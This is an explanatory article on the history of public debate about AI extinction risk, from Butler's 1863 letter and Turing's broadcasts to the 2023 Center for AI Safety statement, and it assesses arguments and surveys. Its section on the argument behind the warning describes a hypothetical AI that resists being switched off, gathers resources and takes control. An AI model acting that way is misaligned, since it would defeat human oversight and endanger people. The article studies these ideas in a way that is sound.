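# Public Discussion of AI Extinction Risk: Its History, the Ethics Forums That Took It Up, and Its Place Beside Climate Change and Pandemics

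## What do "AI extinction risk" and "ethics-focused public forum" mean?

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of every human. Writers have imagined machines displacing humanity since the nineteenth century, but the warning became part of ordinary political debate only in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the debate since then has taken place in ethics-focused public forums, which are bodies or event series that are open to the public and whose stated purpose is moral discussion. The term covers ethical societies, ethics centres, debate and lecture series, and churches.

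### Extinction, existential risk and AI takeover

Speakers at public events often confuse extinction risk with two broader ideas. Extinction risk covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count, although it would be by far the worst in history.

Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom called dangers existential only if they are both global and terminal, meaning that they would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A brutal world regime that nobody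 could ever overthrow would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if the population under it stayed alive and grew. If the regime fell after ten years, it would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could rebuild.

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. Humanity may or may not survive. Bostrom's catalogue of disasters lists a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) twice, once among sudden events that wipe out intelligent life and again among futures in which the machine takes control and carries out the faulty goals it was given. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

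Taken strictly, Bostrom's wording implies that the death of every human being might not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carried on, because "intelligent life that began on Earth" is a larger category than the human species. A reference entry on the web forum LessWrong, *existential risk*, repeats a clarification from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford that "humanity" in this context does not mean *Homo sapiens*. Few people outside philosophy use "existential risk" this way. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the think tank Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reports that writers more often mean the end of our species.

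Some outcomes are even harder to classify. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which the economy, the state and culture gradually come to depend less on people, until people lose their influence over all three without anyone having seized power. In culture, for example, AI systems produce ideas and entertainment faster than anyone can follow, and people become passive consumers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, would call this existential only if the loss were permanent and people had no realistic way to reverse it, so handing decisions to machines would not qualify if people could still take them back.

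The distinctions matter when someone quotes a number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the exact question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. The heading over these results mentions only extinction, but a respondent who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer as one who expected people to survive as powerless dependants. The results therefore do not show how many specialists expect extinction.

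Predicting extinction also requires more argument than predicting the other outcomes. People live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and some tend to adapt even after terrible events. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why efforts to stop the disaster would fail and also, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, why survival and recovery would fail everywhere. Evidence that AI could crash a power grid or start a war supports only an early step in that argument.

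### The argument behind the warning

Suppose engineers build an AI system that is better than people at planning and getting results, and its goal gives no weight to human welfare. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and when nobody can switch the system off. Taking resources that people need and disabling anyone who could switch it off would both serve the system's goal, so it could kill people without being hostile to them.

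In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, made the same point in a blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writing that the more likely danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way".

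In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out three premises the argument needs. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to people in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. The second is that engineers can do so fairly soon. The third is that the machine's goals are liable to drift away from human ones unless its makers take great care. He bases the third on two ideas from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable system will tend to adopt certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, whatever its final goal.

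The simplest objection is that a machine so clever would see that killing people is wrong. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued something close to this against the orthogonality thesis. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since a system built to maximise paperclip output could know everything about human morality and still not share it. His reply is good if it is possible to understand a moral rule without caring about it, as a competent fraudster seems to. Some philosophers believe this is impossible because moral truths move every mind that grasps them, and if they are right, the reply fails.

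Even a successful reply shows only that safety is not guaranteed, not that the systems companies actually build will have indifferent goals. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) also raises a doubt about the classic version, which assumes that a very intelligent machine always acts to maximize whatever its goal specifies. Humans are the most generally intelligent species known, and they do not obviously behave that way.

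### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety and AI ethics are two research fields that study harm from AI, and both outsiders and insiders easily mix up their names. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a talk that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing.

AI safety researchers concentrate on loss of control over very capable systems and on other catastrophic outcomes. AI ethics researchers concentrate on problems with systems already in use, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, deepfakes, the use of other people's creative work, and the energy used in training. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as a contrast between control and justice. If a hospital program ranked patients wrongly,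 a safety researcher would want to know why it pursued the wrong target and whether people could still correct a more capable version. An ethics researcher would want to know whose records went into it, which patients were worse off as a result, and who is accountable.

People used to describe the difference as long-term versus near-term. In 2024, Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, proposed dropping those labels because many specialists by then expected the critical breakthrough within ten years.

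AI ethics and AI safety researchers share many concerns but rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Only the ethics papers used terms related to injustice and facial recognition, and only the safety papers used terms related to catastrophic risk. Papers in both fields raised concerns about systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, unreliable tests and weak regulation. Yet the study classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", meaning that they neither dealt substantially with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. The word suggests a refusal to talk, which is too strong for many of these papers, since a technical study of image recognition may have no reason to mention ethics. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright,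 and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. But they sorted papers by keyword, and by that measure about half of the researchers with two or more papers had done some work touching both fields.

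Some AI ethics researchers are wary of talk of extinction partly because they believe it distracts the public from harms that AI causes now. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis.

### Kinds of ethics forum

An outsider can't tell what a forum will discuss from the word "ethics" in its name, so the programme of talks is a better guide. Ethics, the study of right and wrong, is much older and broader than the research field called AI ethics. It covers both whether a company may risk everyone's lives and whether a bank's software treats loan applicants fairly. The IEET has "ethics" in its name and publishes on existential risk. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, by contrast, is one of the two from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their AI ethics papers. A newer professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has both "safe" and "ethical" in its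 name.

The forums that have taken up AI differ in purpose and in who pays for them.

| Kind | What it is for | Who usually pays | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership ethical society | Regular talks and meetings for people who want a moral community without a creed | Members' subscriptions, gifts and legacies, hire of the society's rooms | Conway Hall Ethical Society, London; New York Society for Ethical Culture |
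| Ethics centre | Advice, teaching and public events on practical moral questions | Donors, fees for advice and training, ticket sales; sometimes a host university | The Ethics Centre, Sydney; Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, California |
| Debate series run by a charity | Speakers argue for and against a motion, often with an audience vote | A founding donor or family foundation, other gifts, ticket sales | Munk Debates, Toronto; Open to Debate, New York |
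| Lecture series | An invited speaker develops a case at length | An endowment, a university or a broadcaster | Reith Lectures (BBC); Gifford Lectures (Scottish universities) |
| Faith body | Moral teaching for believers and, often, advice to governments | Believers' gifts, investments and property | The Holy See; the Church of England |

These categories overlap, since an ethics centre may stage debates and an ethical society may run a named annual lecture. The format still affects what an audience hears about extinction. A debate needs a motion that people can vote for or against, which suits "AI is an existential threat" better than a question about how such a threat compares with others. A lecturer can build a long argument and may face only a few questions at the end. Funding matters most where a sponsor has a stake in the answer, as an AI company would, or a charity that also funds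 AI safety research.

### Framing and agenda-setting

A forum can influence people who leave with their opinions unchanged. Communication researchers describe such influence with the terms "framing" and "agenda-setting".

To frame an issue is to present it so that some of its aspects stand out. As Entman (1993) defines it in *Framing*, this selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those involved, or what to do about it. In his example, American reporters covering foreign affairs during the cold war presented civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

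Small changes in wording can have large effects. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. 72% chose a programme that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble. When they were told instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

Two public talks about one company's chatbot could contain only true statements and still leave their audiences with different problems in mind. One speaker might describe a firm racing to build something it may be unable to control, call this reckless and ask for an international halt. The other might describe a product that learned prejudice from its training data, call this unjust and ask for independent audits.

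Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such frames in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software grouped words that people use in similar contexts. One Twitter group, which they labelled "Existential Risk", centred on "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Philosophers carefully distinguish takeover from extinction, but the two appear together in ordinary talk. The study also shows how people combine frames to suit their own purposes. An entrepreneur may connect AI chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic may connect them with runaway machines or environmental damage.

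Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think are important, rather than over their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were not yet committed to a candidate, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then measured how much coverage each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items. McCombs and Shaw warned that this did not prove the media had caused the match. Editors might have been following their readers' interests, or both might have been responding to events. The study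 also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it could not show that any particular voter had picked up an issue from the news.

For AI, agenda-setting would mean that a month of front-page stories about extinction led more people to name AI as a leading problem, even if the number who believed it would kill everyone did not rise. Later work has made the distinction between agenda-setting and framing less clear. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers moved from studying the prominence of whole issues to studying the prominence of particular features within an issue. If a newspaper ran twenty stories about AI in a month, nineteen on extinction and one on biased hiring software, it would push AI up the list of public concerns and also focus readers' concern about AI on extinction.

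## Who warned the public about machines taking over before 2014?

### A letter to a newspaper

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had arrived in the colony at about the time Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler later became a novelist, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited him on machines taking over in 1951.

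Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. They had developed from the lever to the giant steamship far faster than animals evolve. He saw a form of natural selection in this, because people improved the machines that served them and let the others die out. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that humanity was building its own successor as ruler of the earth.

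Butler did not expect the machines that succeeded humanity to kill anyone. People would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than they did in their wild state. The machines would have good reason to look after people, who would feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. In modern terms this is a takeover without extinction. Butler realised that this protection would last only as long as the machines needed people. He allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, and pointed out that they already helped to make other machines.

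Samuel Butler ended his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if readers thought this was impossible, that proved they were already slaves.

It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant, since he was clearly enjoying himself when he wrote of "a fertile union between two steam engines." He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. Some reviewers thought those chapters mocked Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition. *The Press* reprinted his letter in 1935 and called it the most notable of his contributions to the paper. His argument has an obvious gap, because the comparison with evolution doesn't explain why a machine would do anything its owner did not want.

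### "Electronic brains"

The next wave of alarm came with the first electronic computers. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, the wartime commander, told a meeting of radio engineers that a "revolution of the mind" was coming. He said that machines already had memory, and that engineers were designing some that would show choice and judgement and play mediocre chess.

Newspapers around the world reported the speech. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, quotes press warnings from the period that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One article predicted that humans would perish as victims of "their own brain products". The press also compared computers to nuclear weapons when both were still new. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog,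 quotes a press description of an early model of Turing's ACE computer as "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

These are the most lurid phrases, and neither piece measures how common they were. The blog post also records wild optimism, such as Maurice Wilkes's forecast that his Cambridge computer might solve philosophical problems too hard for the human mind. People in authority mostly tried to temper such claims. The mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the word "brain", because a computer does only what its instructions tell it to do. Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and head of the laboratory that was building the ACE, announced the project on BBC radio in November 1946. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a history of BBC talks on mechanical intelligence, Jones (2016) finds no anxiety in Darwin's account, which presented the machine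 as a tool for mathematics.

In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a public lecture that no machine would ever write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair because another machine would be the best judge of a machine's poem. A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He raised the possibility that machines could be hostile and mentioned the people in Butler's novel who had guarded against it.

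### Turing's talks of 1951

Turing himself gave the public this warning in 1951, including in a BBC series in which five British computer pioneers each spoke for about twenty minutes. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that the transcripts contain repeated reassurances that the work was not leading towards electronic brains. Hartree told listeners that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Wilkes closed the series by remarking that nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge.

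Turing took the other side in his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer can do the work of any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Hartree had invoked the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that the machine follows orders but said the people giving them don't always know what the consequences will be. This point matters for later versions of the warning because it explains how an obedient machine could surprise its makers.

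Towards the end he asked what would happen to people if machines came to think more intelligently than they did. Even if people stayed in charge, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might in theory overtake humanity too, but he said nobody worries about this because these animals have lived beside people for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

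Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Assuming intelligent machines were possible, he expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He gave no date and did not say that anyone would be killed.

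Turing gave this talk to The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Each week a guest spoke and a panel responded. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A broadcast discussion society was thus among the first venues for the claim that machines would take over. It is unclear how many people heard the talk. The catalogue of Turing's papers lists it only as a lecture to the society, and accounts of his broadcasts often leave it out.

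Proudfoot calls Turing's response to the panic "gentle mockery", though with a serious edge. The Oxford University Press post goes further and portrays him as a satirist of the people who now fear AI, but that reading depends on how the post edits his words. The post presents the line about the pig and the rat as a joke signalled by the reference to *Erewhon*, but the two come from different talks. It also omits Turing's next point, that the danger from machines was much closer than the danger from animals, and quotes the word "remote" without "but not astronomically remote". With those words restored, the passage is a dry and fairly careful statement about probability. A friend from his Cambridge college recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", which seems a better guide than either reading alone.

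The BBC broadcast the series on the Third Programme, its network for serious music and talk. Jones puts a typical audience there at around 90,000, while popular programmes on the other networks drew a few million. About a third of the Third Programme's listeners were working class, by a rather wide definition. Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, not "because it frightens me".

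The following January, Turing, Jefferson and Newman debated *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) on the same network, with the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite chairing. Listeners were again more interested in whether machines could think than in the warning Turing had broadcast. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, another essay by Proudfoot for *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the BBC's poll of the audience, in which 54% gave the programme an A or A+. Some complained that the speakers never defined thinking, and others objected that thought was a gift from God to man alone. None of the comments she quotes is about machines taking control.

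### How the warning acquired premises

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), first warned of a more immediate danger than machines taking over. In a BBC talk in April 1951, he predicted that automatic machinery would become as cheap as a single labourer and that a few owners might make quick fortunes while their former workers had no jobs. Jones knows of no other BBC speaker of the period who recognised that computers might cause social problems.

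In 1960 Wiener also published an argument about control in *Science*. He argued that machines that learn can outdo the people who program them, as a draughts program had recently done by beating its author. They also work so fast that people may notice a mistake too late to stop it. And they pursue the purpose people actually gave them, which may differ from the one people intended. Wiener compared this with old stories about magic that grants wishes to the letter, a theme Isaac Asimov's robot stories had also explored. He advised people to be quite sure, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one they really want.

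Wiener's argument closes the gap in Butler's letter, because the machine needs no ambition to do harm. *Science* was read largely by professionals, and one of them, Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, replied in the journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that its "intentions" are only those of its programmer. But Wiener's worry, like Turing's, was about instructions whose results the programmer did not foresee, and it did not depend on machines having a will.

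I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the best-known step in the argument in 1965, in a volume of technical papers on computing. Burden and colleagues quote the passage in their history of the field.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
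3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easy to miss because the paper was hopeful. Good opened it by saying that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon.

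The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. A machine that can improve on itself may still run into diminishing returns. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first gain. The definition also compares the machine with any single person, but large teams with laboratories and factories design modern computers. A machine could outperform every individual engineer and still make slower progress than the industry. An explosion remains possible, but whether it happens depends on how hard the improvements are.

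In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this point the "singularity", a word the mathematician John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for technical progress too rapid to comprehend. If people could neither prevent nor confine it, Vinge wrote, one possible result was the "physical extinction of the human race". The astronomer Martin Rees, who was also worried about humanity's prospects, later placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to some Christians' belief in the Rapture, when they expect to be taken up to heaven.

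Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was less of a fringe figure. In April 2000 he published a long essay in *Wired*, a general-interest magazine, about his concerns over robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, which unlike earlier weapons might be able to copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up research in the most dangerous areas. The Oxford University Press post quotes his phrase "the further perfection of extreme evil" as an example of excessive fear of AI, but in the essay it refers to the destructive power that new technology would give malicious individuals. Joy warned about such misuse as well as about machines replacing people. The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had considered the technologies in isolation and ignored how societies adapt to and restrain them.

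Bostrom wrote his 2002 paper on existential risk for academics, a much smaller readership than Joy's. It listed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts so that readers could compare them. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a safe superintelligence. He expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to gain nearly absolute physical power, so he thought everything depended on making it friendly. The institute later stopped trying to build such a system and studied its dangers instead.

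Wiener and Good made arguments whose premises a critic can identify and attack one by one. Burden and colleagues undersell them by describing everything before the 2000s as speculation and crediting Yudkowsky and Bostrom with the start of rigorous work. The later writers added the assumption that a machine maximises its goal, from which they could derive behaviour that earlier writers had only imagined. The discussion moved to online communities and a few research centres, where most of the public never encountered it.

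### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

To find out what newspaper readers saw about AI, Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected all of the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism about AI, both on five-point scales. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. One listed concern was "loss of control", with the example of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

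A paragraph counted as expressing a concern if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. Fast and Horvitz chose this rule after testing it on the topic of military uses of AI. It included every relevant paragraph that any worker had spotted, but about one in five of the paragraphs it included was a mistake. Requiring two ticks eliminated the mistakes but missed 41% of the relevant paragraphs.

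Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the newspaper data to detect the same worry in Reddit posts, and found a similar trend from 2010 to 2015.

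The increase is probably real but starts from almost nothing. The workers found loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year, and Fast and Horvitz did not check the error rate for that concern. Some of the growth also came in 2014 or later, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were making headlines. Horvitz was also involved in the discussion he was studying. He had co-chaired a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California on the long-term future of their field, and a front-page story about it appeared in 2009, just before coverage took off. He and Fast mention the story as one possible influence, alongside technical progress in neural networks.

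### Is an old fear an empty one?

People who doubt the warning often cite this history, arguing that humans have always feared their creations would turn on them and that, because it has never happened, the present fear is empty too. The Oxford University Press post makes a version of this case. It describes the disagreement in the 1940s as "exactly the same" as the one in 2017, and likens modern pessimists to the people Turing mocked.

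Warnings about machines taking over have not been constant. For three decades, *New York Times* coverage of AI was more hopeful than fearful and rarely mentioned loss of control. Alarm seems to come in bursts when new machines appear, after 1946 and again after 2009. These bursts could be a recurring panic or a sensible public reaction to news.

A bigger problem with the inference is that most of the early warnings were conditional: people may lose control of machines if machines come to think better than they do. Nobody had built such a machine in 1863 or 1951, so the fact that people stayed in control is very little evidence of what would happen once somebody did. In 1670 the Italian Jesuit Francesco Lana de Terzi designed a flying ship and warned that such vessels could drop fire on cities. For more than two centuries anyone could have dismissed this as an old fear that never came true,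 until an Italian airman dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911.

A record of failed predictions is also less informative when the predictions are of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This does not apply to predictions of a takeover that leaves people alive, since the survivors could record it.

The objection does give reason to distrust predicted dates. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The objection also weakens appeals to public fear, because if people fear machines partly because they grew up with *Frankenstein*, widespread fear is poor evidence of danger. Anyone who cites that fear as a reason has to defend premises like Wiener's.

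The same post makes a better argument about timing. In 1952 Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance in his conversation test with no questions barred. The post, written in 2018, accepted this forecast and concluded that planning for AI disaster made no more sense than worrying about diseases that astronauts might bring back from distant solar systems. Turing had been bolder the year before, when he told BBC listeners that by the end of the century a machine's typed answers would probably be very hard to tell from a man's. The longer forecast proved too cautious. Gonçalves (2024) wrote in *Passed the Turing Test* that machines could now pass, 28 years before Turing's hundred years were up. A machine that can hold a conversation cannot necessarily seize power, but the advice not to plan can no longer rest on Turing's 100-year forecast.

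## How did AI extinction become a mainstream public claim after 2014?

Before 2014, public warnings that machines might end humanity came mostly from novelists, mathematicians and researchers with small audiences. Since then, celebrities, prize-winning AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have repeated the warning, and in 2026 one company included a version of it in its share prospectus. Attention rose sharply in 2014, 2023 and 2026 and fell in between.

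### Hawking, Musk and the first open letter

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, to argue that the danger from AI was real. Their article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, named only Hawking in its headline. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They also repeated I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve their own designs. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, the scientists wrote, humanity would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI more or less that way.

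The comparison with aliens assumes that superhuman AI is coming, which was the point in dispute. The four scientists cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as evidence of progress, but none of these was close to being able to outwit a government. They also complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Three of the four scientists had a stake in such research because they advised one of those institutes, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014).

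Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Bostrom argued that before anyone built the first superintelligence, people might have to solve the "control problem" of giving it goals compatible with human survival. He thought this would be surprisingly hard, because most goals have unforeseen and unwanted consequences once a programmer turns them into code. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August.

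Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave it a much larger audience. He recommended the book on Twitter that month and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a message that users shared and liked thousands of times, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Elon Musk*. By October he was asking governments to regulate AI. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, according to the Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

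Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, so they were easy to dismiss as outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, set out to recruit AI researchers. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and then published an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of neural networks, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

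The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than anything Hawking or Musk had said. Its signatories endorsed research on "avoiding potential pitfalls" and agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "takeover". Many people could sign it without believing that AI might kill anyone, and one signatory, LeCun, later rejected that idea with scorn. The list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers feared in 2015.

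The letter did bring money and respectability to the subject. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that on 15 January Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants, which the institute would administer. The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage by the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*. That December Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI, partly out of the same worry. Some of its staff left a few years later to start Anthropic, and by then people who took the warning seriously were running the companies that would build the technology.

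### ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon holding conversations with a machine. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, whose signatories asked AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 1,000 signatories and quoted their complaint about "an out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds".

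Few people at the leading labs signed the letter, and the labs did not pause. Musk signed, but the Los Angeles Times noted in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) that reports soon emerged of him backing a rival to ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about this claim on 30 March, people in the briefing room laughed.

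In May Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, which made it hard for critics to claim that he did not understand the technology. He warned about people misusing AI as well as about machines taking over, and told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop "the bad actors from using it for bad things".

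### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement of 22 words that became one of the most influential texts in the debate. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...".

"Extinction" is the narrowest and most severe term available, but the rest of the sentence commits a signatory to fairly little. It contains no probability, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. It leaves open whether the machines would act on their own or under the orders of terrorists. It also calls for "a" priority, not the highest one. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence gave no guidance on how to reduce the risk or who should do so.

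The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. It then passed to the AI labs, where employees signed it.

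The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* mainly to make fears of extinction from AI easier to voice. The preamble describes the difficulty of raising the most severe risks as an "obstacle" and sets out to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Two engineers who worked side by side might both have feared extinction but kept quiet to avoid looking like cranks. A public list of respected names would show them that others shared their fear. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" and said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

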